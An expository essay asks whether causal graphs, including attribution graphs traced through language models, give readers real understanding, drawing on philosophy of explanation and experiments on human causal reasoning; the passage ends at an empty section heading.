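# Whether Causal Graphs Are an Explanation People Can Understand

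## Causal graphs and the graphs drawn of language models

A causal graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node stands for something that can vary, such as whether a person smokes or how high a flame burns, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first can change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces causal modeling to the 1920s, especially to the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. Computer scientists, economists, epidemiologists and philosophers have since added to the field.

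Since 2025, researchers have also drawn causal graphs of the computation inside language models, the systems behind chatbots. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe what happens inside a neural network in terms people can understand, so a graph that closely matches the network's computation could still fail as an explanation if people cannot work out from it what the network does. Whether they can depends partly on the people and partly on what the nodes and arrows stand for.

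### Nodes, arrows and paths

Scheines, in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, uses the example of smoking, yellowed fingers and lung cancer. Smoking stains the fingers and smoking causes cancer, so one arrow runs from smoking to yellowed fingers and another from smoking to lung cancer. He adds that damage to the cilia, the tiny hairs that line the airways, might lie between smoking and the cancer. With that step drawn in, the graph has four nodes:

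yellowed fingers ← smoking → airway damage → lung cancer

An arrow is also called an edge. A path is any series of edges connected end to end, whichever way they point, so a path leads from yellowed fingers through smoking to lung cancer. A directed path, or chain, is a path whose arrows all point the same way, such as the one from smoking through airway damage to lung cancer. Smoking is a common cause of yellowed fingers and airway damage because it has an arrow to each. Most of the theory deals with directed acyclic graphs, in which no chain leads from a node back to itself.

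Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which nodes the graph includes. In the three-node version, smoking is a direct cause of lung cancer. In the four-node version, it acts through airway damage. Scheines allows a graph to leave out intermediate steps like this one and other causes of cancer such as asbestos, but not common causes. If some gene led people both to smoke and to develop cancer, a graph without the gene would be wrong. Missing arrows also have meaning. Scheines draws no arrow from yellowed fingers to lung cancer, and so claims that the stains do not cause the disease.

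### What an arrow asserts

An arrow in a causal graph represents a claim about what an intervention could change. Scheines describes an ideal manipulation as a change to one variable that doesn't directly change any other. Bleaching a smoker's stained fingers would come close, and it would not change the person's risk of cancer. Stopping the person from smoking could change both the stains and the risk. In general, a manipulation can change only the manipulated variable and those downstream of it. Scheines concedes that this account is circular, because manipulating something already means causing it to change. The account is still useful because it connects the graph to experiments that could show the graph is wrong.

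The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stricter version. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X changes Y when all the other variables are held fixed in at least one way. In the encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter, which has the value 1 when someone presses it and 0 otherwise. Turning up the gas changes the flame only while someone presses the igniter, but that is enough for an arrow from gas level to flame. A grill in which gas and igniter each added something to the flame would have the same two arrows, so someone who learns only the graph learns which variables affect the flame but not how they combine.

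This reading of arrows owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and to the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. According to Scheines, Pearl first linked graphs to probability so that robots could store their uncertainty about the world efficiently, a use that involved no causal claims. Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues trace the theory of interventions to work by Strotz and Wold in 1960, and then to their own in 1993. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) surveys several formal and informal meanings that authors attach to the same kind of drawing, so a reader who has only the picture cannot tell which one its author meant. Dawid prefers a version with extra nodes that represent the interventions.

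Other diagrams of boxes and lines look like causal graphs but mean different things. In a flow chart, arrows give the order of steps, such as a doctor asking about smoking, then inspecting the fingers, then ordering a scan. In an argument map, an arrow runs from a reason to the conclusion it supports. Yellowed fingers are evidence of smoking, so the arrow would run from the fingers to smoking, the reverse of the causal one. A correlation network joins any two quantities that tend to vary together, usually with plain lines. It would join yellowed fingers to lung cancer because both are more common in smokers. Someone who mistook that line for a causal arrow from the fingers to cancer would expect bleaching the fingers to prevent cancer.

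Correlations often cannot show which way the arrows point. Scheines compares a chain from A through B to C, the same chain reversed, and a graph in which B is a common cause of A and C. All three predict that A and C are unrelated among cases with the same value of B, so observing that pattern alone does not show which graph is right, though an experiment on B could.

### The parts of a language model

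A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and produces new text one token at a time. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of component in these layers. Attention moves information from one token's position to another, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes information within a position. Each component adds its result to a running total at each position. After the last layer, the model computes an output score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to produce it next.

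Neurons, the individual units of an MLP, make poor nodes because a typical neuron responds to many seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that they treat as one unit and try to name. For example, one feature in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic is active on the word "digital" and on close relatives such as "digitize".

A circuit is a part of a model's computation graph that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers were searching for circuits before the current graphs existed. According to *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), much of that earlier work used whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and looked for one circuit per task, such as addition.

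### How researchers build an attribution graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are features, and each graph covers one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for building these graphs, which begins with a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for parts of the language model.

The researchers make the stand-in by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the running total at its layer. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active and the sum is its activation; otherwise its activation is zero. An active feature adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to the imitated MLP output of its own layer and every later layer. Training penalises both mismatches with the real MLP outputs and having many features active at once.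 The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active at each token.

The replacement model is the language model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. On prompts chosen to exclude the easiest predictions, its most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model only half the time.

So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record certain scaling factors and which positions its attention components drew information from, and hold these fixed in the corrected version. They also add back the transcoder's error at every layer and position. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly, but only for that prompt. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve near one point and departs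 from it further away. An identical output also doesn't prove that the two models reach it by the same steps.

The attribution graph is a graph of this local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- Embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
- Feature nodes, one for each feature active at each token position.
- Error nodes, for the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and researchers cannot interpret them.
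- Output nodes, for the likeliest next tokens. The researchers include enough of these to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

Every edge has a number. For an edge from a source feature s to a target t, it is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. The weight w adds up every route from source to target that passes through no other feature. Because the researchers have frozen the attention patterns and scaling factors, w is a constant for the prompt, and the target's total input is simply the sum of its incoming edges:

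h(t) = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s

Suppose two active features feed a third. The first has activation 2 and weight 0.5, so its edge is 1.0. The second has activation 3 and weight −0.1, so its edge is −0.3. The third feature's input is the sum of these edges, 0.7, so it is active if its threshold is 0.5. Setting the first feature to zero would lower the input to −0.3 and switch the third feature off.

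Inside the local replacement model, an edge therefore has an exact interventionist meaning, which is the amount by which the target's input would fall if someone set the source to zero and kept every other node as it was. The arithmetic is close to that of the structural equation models that Scheines describes, in which each variable equals a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an error term. Apart from the threshold, contributions add up, and the multiplication in the gas grill has no counterpart. Freezing attention makes this simplicity possible, but as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the edges then omit any effect that a feature has on the attention patterns. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula, the product of activation and weight, to models that handle images as well as text.

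These edges are much narrower in scope than the arrow from smoking to lung cancer, which concerns smokers in general. Each edge in an attribution graph concerns a single prompt, and features that are inactive on that prompt normally don't appear in the graph. In a joint account by several laboratories that reproduced or extended the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". Such a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it cannot directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

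### An example: completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The 18-layer model assigns a probability of 0.992 to the continuation "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its initials.

The simplified graph has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features active on "Digital" have positive edges to features that the researchers label "say D_", which raise the score of tokens matching that pattern, where the underscore stands for any letter. Likewise, features active on "Analytics" lead to "say _A", and those on "Group" lead to "say _G". The "D" and "A" paths meet in features labelled "say DA_". All three paths lead to "say DAG", and from there to the output. Each group of features also has a direct edge to the output. Other features,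 which detect that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the acronym begins with N, also add to the score.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, which is odd because the model has to skip it to get the right answer. The researchers suspect that the word acts mainly through attention patterns, which their method does not explain.

The researchers then tested the arrows on the original model, with its attention patterns held fixed. They set all the features in one group to the negative of their usual values and measured the effect on the other groups. Suppressing each word's features lowered the activity of the features for its initial, and "say DA_" fell when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts. The effects varied a good deal in size. Suppressing "say _A" at the standard strength barely changed the output, and they saw an effect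 only at five times that strength.

These experiments test some arrows better than others. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, with attention frozen, the effect along a single edge is almost certain to match the prediction, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. Results two or more steps downstream, such as a change in "say DA_" after an intervention on "Digital", are informative because the graph's prediction about the original model could be wrong there.

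### Full, pruned and published graphs

Researchers use the words "attribution graph" for three objects of very different size.

The full graph contains every active feature at every token position and all the edges between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and Ameisen and colleagues consider graphs of this size too large for anyone to view whole.

An algorithm produces the pruned graph by removing the nodes and edges with the least measured influence on the output. The default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, but the result often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Some pruned graphs are much smaller. For another acronym prompt, about an "International Advanced Security Group", the default settings leave 55 nodes, and the lightest pruning that the researchers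 display leaves 236. They explore pruned graphs in an interactive viewer, which shows a node's strongest connections and examples of text on which it is active when they click on it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the viewer takes some time to master.

The researchers draw the published figure by hand from the pruned graph. They choose the parts they find most important, merge features with similar roles into labelled boxes called supernodes, and draw arrows between the boxes. The figure for the acronym prompt has about nine boxes between the prompt and the output. Lindsey and colleagues describe such figures as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They also took the figures from the prompts on which the method worked, and they estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

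A single box illustrates how much detail the published figure omits from the pruned graph. In the figure, "say DA_" is one of nine boxes. In the interactive graph, one of the features inside that box has 35 listed inputs, whose absolute strengths add up to 1. The strongest inputs are a "digital" feature at 0.098, a feature for "analyses" at 0.083, and an error node at 0.071. Five error nodes together supply about 14% of the total, and a feature labelled "say a short acronym" has a small negative effect, at −0.020. Readers can learn from the figure that the "D" and "A" paths meet in this box, but not that some of the input to one of its features comes from nodes that nobody can interpret.

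Most readers of the original papers will have seen the published figures first, with the viewer as an optional extra. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit-Tracer*, have since released a free software library that builds, displays and tests attribution graphs, and they tried it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Anyone who uses it on a new prompt starts from the graph itself and has to select, merge and label its parts alone.

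## What counts as understanding a causal graph

Someone who has studied the graph for the acronym "NDAG" might understand the drawing without understanding the language model. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding, the thing a person understands, from its vehicle, the representation through which they understand it (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding*, 2021). A map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle, and the layout of the streets is the object. A person can learn what all the map's colours and symbols mean and still get lost.

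A reader can use an attribution graph to try to understand either the local replacement model or the language model. The graph describes the local replacement model exactly, but it describes the language model only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the language model computes. Researchers can measure faithfulness without involving readers, but they need readers to measure understanding.

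### What-if questions, mechanisms and grasping

The philosopher James Woodward holds that a good explanation lets people answer what-if questions. Someone who can explain why the flame on a gas grill is high should be able to say what would happen with less gas, or if nobody pressed the igniter. By this standard, the bare graph of the grill gives only partial understanding, because it shows that the igniter matters but not that there would be no flame without it. The numbers on an attribution graph's edges supply the missing information, at least for a reader willing to do the arithmetic.

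Mechanists, such as the philosophers William Bechtel and Carl Craver, ask for more than correct predictions. They think that explaining how a heart pumps blood requires identifying its parts, saying what each part does and showing how their arrangement produces the pumping. A person might correctly predict that a faster heartbeat moves more blood and still know nothing about valves. Bechtel and Craver disagree about what an explanation is. For Craver, it is the mechanism itself, which exists whether or not anyone can follow a description of it. Bechtel treats explaining as something people do with representations such as diagrams, so a diagram that nobody can follow would be a poor explanation, however accurate.

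Other philosophers concentrate on what it takes to grasp an explanation. Stephen Grimm's example, which the encyclopedia reproduces, is a causal graph with arrows from Z to S, from S to R and X, from X to W, and from Y to both S and X. A person could memorise all six arrows and have six true beliefs, but in Grimm's view, understanding also requires being able to anticipate how a change in one variable will or won't change the others. A person with this ability could work out that changing Z can change W through S and X, that changing X cannot change R, and that changing Z would affect nothing else if S were held fixed.

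Henk de Regt and Catherine Elgin likewise connect understanding to abilities, such as drawing new inferences and dealing with new cases. For example, mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an engine they have never seen. Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan object that ordinary knowledge involves abilities too, so understanding needs no special mental power. Their objection matters little for testing, because it is compatible with the claim that people who understand a graph can do things that people who have only memorised its arrows cannot.

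To understand a causal graph, a reader must grasp its nodes as well as its arrows. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. By this standard, a reader who knows the label "say DA_" in the acronym graph grasps that node only if they can also pick out texts on which its features would be active.

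It is less clear how much understanding one person can pass to another by telling. In Duncan Pritchard's example, someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. They now know the cause, but Pritchard expects them to keep asking how it produces the effect. Grimm replies that telling is sometimes enough. Someone who says they are late because of "traffic" seems to pass on their understanding at once, because the listener already knows how traffic delays people. Published attribution graphs come with text that tells readers what the graphs show, so an experiment to find out what a graph adds would need a comparison group that read only the text.

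### Felt and tested understanding

Felt understanding is a reader's own sense or rating of having understood, while tested understanding is what the reader can do with an explanation. The philosopher Carl Hempel was wary of tying explanation to understanding because bad explanations can satisfy people. The encyclopedia gives conspiracy theories as an example. De Regt argues that feeling you understand is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, adds that people can be wrong about whether they understand.

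Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured this kind of mistake in 2002 and named it the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
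3. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Later researchers used data from two of the studies to estimate the drop at about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). People overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their understanding of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals.

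Training does not reliably remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which people with degrees overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as wifi. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may do the same. If so, the researchers who draw attribution graphs may overrate how well they understand them as much as newcomers do.

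Psychologists disagree about the cause of the illusion. The traditional account is that people recognise the general causal structure of a thing and mistake this for the ability to explain it in detail. Causal graphs would carry a particular risk of this, since they display general causal structure. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* raises the possibility that people asked how well they understand the way a device works instead rate how well they know how to use it. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain a zipper also lowered their rating of how well they understood how snow forms. Some of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence, so a lower rating doesn't show that a person has found a specific gap in their knowledge.

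Irrelevant detail can also raise felt understanding. In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Deena Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that people prefer explanations that mention a more basic science, even when the extra information explains nothing. A follow-up, *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), gives the example of explanations in biology that mention chemistry. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* reports an experiment in which 322 people were more satisfied with longer explanations of psychological findings, and also with those that contained irrelevant neuroscience.

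An attribution graph explains a chatbot's answer in terms of many smaller parts, which may well be relevant. But if people like explanations that contain smaller parts whether or not those parts are relevant, a high rating doesn't show that they used the graph at all.

Studies of AI explanations have found the same problem. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that users felt they understood an AI system after seeing its explanations, yet did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text written by a language model to pictures meant to explain an AI's decisions raised perceived understanding (+0.351) and perceived trust (+0.255). Both are ratings, so they don't show whether participants could predict the system better or had good reason to trust it more. *Not All Explanations Are Sought*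 (2026) also describes the risk that people who feel they understand a system will assume they can control it.

### Four tests

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) lists tests that researchers use on AI explanations, such as whether people can simulate the model's behaviour, detect its errors or make better decisions with its help. Four tests suit causal graphs in particular.

| Test | What the reader has to do | Example from the acronym graph |
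|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Say what will happen under stated conditions | Which boxes become less active if researchers suppress the "Digital" features? |
| Choice of intervention | Pick a change that would bring about a given result | Which features should researchers suppress to remove the "A" but keep the "D"? |
| Error detection | Find a fault in the system or in the graph | Which arrow in this altered copy of the graph is false? |
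| Transfer | Apply what they have learned to a new case | Which boxes should appear in the graph for the "International Advanced Security Group"? |

People can sometimes pass a prediction test without understanding. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, describe how Isaac Newton, in the 1690s, had to say which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the answer correctly, but his explanation for it was wrong. A transfer test would have exposed the mistake, because his explanation would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem.

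A reader could also solve the intervention problem in the table just by finding the box labelled "say _A", without looking at the arrows. To find out whether the arrows help, an experimenter would have to compare readers who saw the whole graph with readers who saw the same boxes without arrows.

Transfer is the hardest of the four tests for an attribution graph, because each graph covers one output on one prompt. *Explanation Navigator* cites studies in which users formed beliefs about the whole system from explanations of single decisions. A fair transfer test would therefore include new cases that the graph does not settle, and give credit to readers who say so.

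Researchers can apply these tests to themselves. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends that scientists register predictions in advance and state theories as formal models, so that failures become visible. Before testing an attribution graph by suppressing a feature, a researcher could write down the effect they expect.

An explanation that does well on one measure may not do well on another. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results for trust, usability, understanding and task performance were often inconsistent. The paper also notes that some explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions even when those predictions were wrong.

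### Faithful heatmaps that did not help

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a prediction test with 1,150 people recruited online, several years before attribution graphs existed. They compared six methods of explaining the decisions of image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Each method produces a heatmap that highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the decision.

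Each participant went through three rounds. In each round they studied five pictures together with the classifier's decisions, and then predicted its decisions on seven new pictures. Most groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them for the new pictures, so participants could not simply read the answer off the explanation. One comparison group saw no heatmaps at all. Another saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, which contained no information about the classifier. The researchers scored each method by its utility:

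Utility = accuracy of people who studied with explanations ÷ accuracy of people who studied without them

A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. The results differed between the three experiments:

- One classifier told huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow. With the best heatmaps, people predicted 84.1% of its decisions in the last round, against 62.9% without heatmaps. The utility of this method over all three rounds was 1.34.
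- Another classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The best methods had a utility of 1.13.
- The last classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six methods helped people predict its decisions.

The uninformative maps had utilities of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94. Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but these results are weak evidence for that because the differences are small and one is in the opposite direction.

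The researchers then compared utility with a standard measure of faithfulness. They removed the parts of each picture that a heatmap marked as most important and recorded how far the classifier's score fell. A bigger fall counts as greater faithfulness. Faithfulness did not predict utility, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful in the two experiments where heatmaps helped. With only six methods, this is weak evidence that faithfulness reduces utility, but it shows that a high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee an explanation people can use. The measure may be part of the problem, because, as Colin and colleagues note, it favours methods that remove parts of the picture in the same way it does.

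They suspect the heatmaps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the classifier but not which feature of that part mattered. A highlighted ear could matter because it is pointed or because it is large. The node labels in an attribution graph are meant to supply this information. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to attribution graphs because the participants were members of the public who spent five to eight minutes on the task, while the users of an attribution graph are often specialists who can study it for hours.

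### A complete wiring diagram

Colin and colleagues remark that a list of all of a classifier's parameters would be perfectly faithful but far too complex to understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a real system for which such complete information exists, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect. Their wiring diagram was accurate enough for a simulation based on it to start up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as if it were a brain and used the usual methods of neuroscience to try to discover how it worked.

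Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the few hundred others, when disabled, stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. That conclusion about the transistors' role is wrong even though the experiment correctly showed the effect of disabling each one.

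They also produced a small causal graph of the chip's regions. They used Granger causality, a statistical method that draws an arrow from one region to another if past activity in the first improves predictions of activity in the second. Some of the arrows were right, such as the one from the registers, which store numbers, to the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But when the chip was running the game Pitfall, the method found no arrow from the accumulator to the registers, although the accumulator does affect them.

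Jonas and Kording compare these results with what students of electrical engineering learn about processors. A processor reads an instruction, decodes it, and switches on the modules that carry it out. One module does arithmetic. It contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Students learn what each module does and how its outputs depend on its inputs. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy from the wiring diagram and the recorded activity.

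Anyone can answer almost any what-if question about the chip by altering a transistor in the simulator and running it again, but they may still have no idea why the result came out as it did. Woodward's standard therefore measures a reader's understanding only if the reader works out the answers rather than just looking them up.

This case supports only limited conclusions. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains. They add that the wiring diagram was useful because it made the simulation possible, and that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. This last point counts in favour of attribution graphs, because each one isolates one output on one prompt. Their nodes are also easier to interpret than transistors, because researchers chose features as nodes in the hope that they could name them.

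*Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* starts from the fact that people do understand chips like the 6502, in the sense that engineers designed the transistor network to have certain features and can modify it to change them. On this view, a complete diagram can be part of an explanation if people also know how to divide it into levels. Supernodes are an attempt to divide a causal graph this way. But the 6502's engineers knew its modules because they had planned them. A language model acquires its features in training, so researchers have no plan to check their supernodes against.

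The study is also limited as evidence here because Jonas and Kording judged for themselves that their results fell short of understanding, and did not test what anyone else could do with the diagram.

### The argument for graphs in five premises

The case for explaining language models with causal graphs depends on five premises. If they all hold and the graph is faithful, people who read it should understand the behaviour it describes. If one fails, readers may still learn something, but perhaps from the accompanying text or a few familiar labels.

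1. *People reason with causal models that resemble graphs.* If they do, a causal graph presents information in a form that their minds already use. The premise would be false if people's judgements regularly broke the rules of such graphs, for instance if people who knew the smoking graph still expected bleached fingers to lower the risk of cancer.

2. *A drawing lets people use such a model.* Having a causal model in mind is different from being able to take one in from a page of boxes and arrows. Experiments would refute this premise if people who received a diagram did no better at prediction or choice of intervention than people who received the same information as text, or no information at all.

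3. *The drawing stays readable at the size needed.* The smoking graph has four nodes, while a pruned attribution graph often has hundreds. The premise would fail if readers could no longer follow paths reliably in graphs large enough to account for the model's behaviour.

4. *What researchers cut does not change the story.* They can make a graph more readable by pruning it harder, but only at a greater risk of removing something important, so this premise and the one about size have to hold for the same graph. It would be false if the missing nodes and edges altered the effects of interventions that readers predict from the graph, or if two equally reasonable pruning thresholds led readers to different accounts of the same output.

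5. *Readers know what each node stands for.* A person can follow every arrow correctly and still misunderstand the model if "say DA_" is a poor description of the features in that box. Strevens's account of grasping suggests how to test this premise: give readers the label and a set of texts, and ask them to pick out those on which the features are active. If they do little better than chance, or if the features in one box turn out to respond to different things, the premise is false for that node.

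## Whether people reason with causal graphs

The first of the five premises is that people reason with mental causal models that resemble graphs. Psychologists usually test this by describing a small, often fictional, causal system to people and asking them to predict one variable from the others or to say what an intervention would do. They then compare the answers with those that follow from the system's causal graph.

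### Causal-model theories

The psychologists Michael Waldmann and Steven Sloman developed causal-model theory, the idea that people reason from a mental model of causes and effects. *Causal beliefs about depression in different cultural groups* contrasts this theory, which is meant to describe how people actually think, with causal Bayes nets, which describe how a perfectly rational person would think. A causal Bayes net is a causal graph with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on its direct causes.

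Alison Gopnik and colleagues applied causal Bayes nets to how children learn. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum added that people also learn which kinds of graph are typical of a subject, and can then learn a new graph from very little data. For example, someone who knows that chemicals can cause diseases and that diseases cause symptoms will consider that asbestos might cause lung cancer, but not that a cough might cause asbestos.

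These theories differ from the older view that people merely learn which events go together. The arrows in a causal graph have a direction, which associations lack, so people who reason with causal models should distinguish between seeing something happen and making it happen. York Hagmayer and Sloman tested this in 2009 with two graphs that predict the same correlations.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people who jog tend to be relaxed and to sleep well. The causal graph might be a chain, in which jogging relaxes people and being relaxed helps them sleep. Or being relaxed might be a common cause of both jogging and sleeping well. Seeing someone jog is equally good evidence that they are relaxed under either graph. But if someone jogs because a doctor ordered them to, their jogging is evidence that they are relaxed only if the graph is the chain. *Mental Models of Causal Structure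 in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reports that participants' answers followed this pattern.

Young children can reason this way in simple cases. Gopnik's "blicket detector" is a machine that switches on when certain objects are placed on it. Children first see two objects switch it on together. If they then see one of the objects switch it on alone, they become less confident that the other has any effect. *Causal learning across domains* reports that preschoolers also used such patterns to devise new interventions.

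Causal information can also improve people's reasoning about probabilities. People often overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer because they neglect how rare the disease is. Krynski and Tenenbaum found that people made this mistake less often when the problem mentioned that benign cysts cause false positives.

A 2024 experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen was closer to reading a graph. Participants chose between two causal models of four variables, each described in words and drawn as a graph. To check the models, they had to work out which of 18 charts of the data would help. About three fifths of participants consistently rejected the false models. Tripling the payment made no difference, so the others probably lacked the ability rather than the motivation.

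Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie reviewed the research on causal reasoning in 2014 and concluded that people's judgements usually move in the direction the graph implies. Ambuehl and colleagues add that the judgements tend not to move as far as they should.

### The Markov condition

A causal graph also shows people which variables they can ignore. Under the Markov condition, once someone knows the values of a variable's direct causes, only variables downstream of it can provide more information about it.

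In the graph yellowed fingers ← smoking → airway damage, smoking causes both effects, which have no other connection. In this example, 100 of 200 people smoke, and each effect occurs in 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* (Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities for a common-cause graph. The table shows how many people in each group have airway damage.

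| | With yellowed fingers | Without yellowed fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Non-smokers | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 68 of 100 (68%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

A doctor who doesn't know whether a patient smokes should look at the patient's fingers, because the chance of airway damage is 68% if they are yellow and 32% if they are not. If the doctor knows that the patient smokes, the chance is 80% whatever the fingers look like. In symbols:

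P(damage | smoking, yellowed fingers) = P(damage | smoking)

Johnson and Ahn (2017) point out in *Causal Mechanisms* that every variable has its own causes and consequences, and that without the Markov condition people would have to consider all of them to predict a single variable. Readers of an attribution graph can avoid the same effort because they can calculate a feature's input from its incoming edges alone.

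### How people violate the condition

*Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning* (Rehder, 2014) reports five experiments in which adults violated the Markov condition. When participants knew the state of the middle variable in a chain, they still judged the final effect more likely if the first cause was present. When two effects shared a cause, participants used one effect to predict the other even though they knew whether the cause was present. In the smoking example, this would mean judging airway damage more likely in a smoker with yellow fingers than in a smoker with clean ones.

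Neither carelessness nor time pressure seems to explain the violations. Rehder found that people sometimes committed them after careful thought. According to *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, researchers have observed them however people learned about the graph, though some studies find fewer when people learn the probabilities from experience.

*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) measured the size of the error in 112 university students. They read about four variables, such as interest rates and retirement savings. The first variable caused two middle variables, and each of those affected the fourth. The descriptions stayed on the screen, so the students didn't have to remember them. Given the state of the first variable, they rated the probability of one of the middle variables from 0 to 100. The other middle variable should have made no difference to their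 ratings, but when every cause made its effects more likely, the ratings were on average 9.6 points higher if it was present than if it was absent.

For other students, Rehder described one of the four links as preventing its effect. The average error fell to 2.5 points, too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

He had predicted this result from a theory about mental shortcuts, which works as follows:

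1. People look for a state of the system that fits all the arrows, such as everything present or everything absent.
2. Starting from that state, they imagine a few others and estimate probabilities from this small sample.
3. Because the sample is small, the starting point has too much influence, so connected variables seem to occur together more often than they should.

If one route makes the final variable more likely and another makes it less likely, no state fits all the arrows, so people have no biased starting point. When Rehder fitted the theory to the individual ratings, it did only slightly better than a version without the biased starting point, even for graphs with no preventive link. The disappearance of the error is better evidence for the theory. Earlier research in *Beyond Markov* also supports it over a rival theory in which information leaks through a node that should block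 it.

Most experiments on the Markov condition used graphs in which every cause makes its effects more likely. Attribution graphs contain both positive and negative edges, so their readers might violate the condition less often.

People also make mistakes when two causes share an effect. Suppose a university admits some students for their ability and others because their parents donate money. Someone who learns that one of its students has rich parents should become less confident of the student's ability. People often adjust their judgements in this direction, but usually too little.

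### Mechanisms that people add themselves

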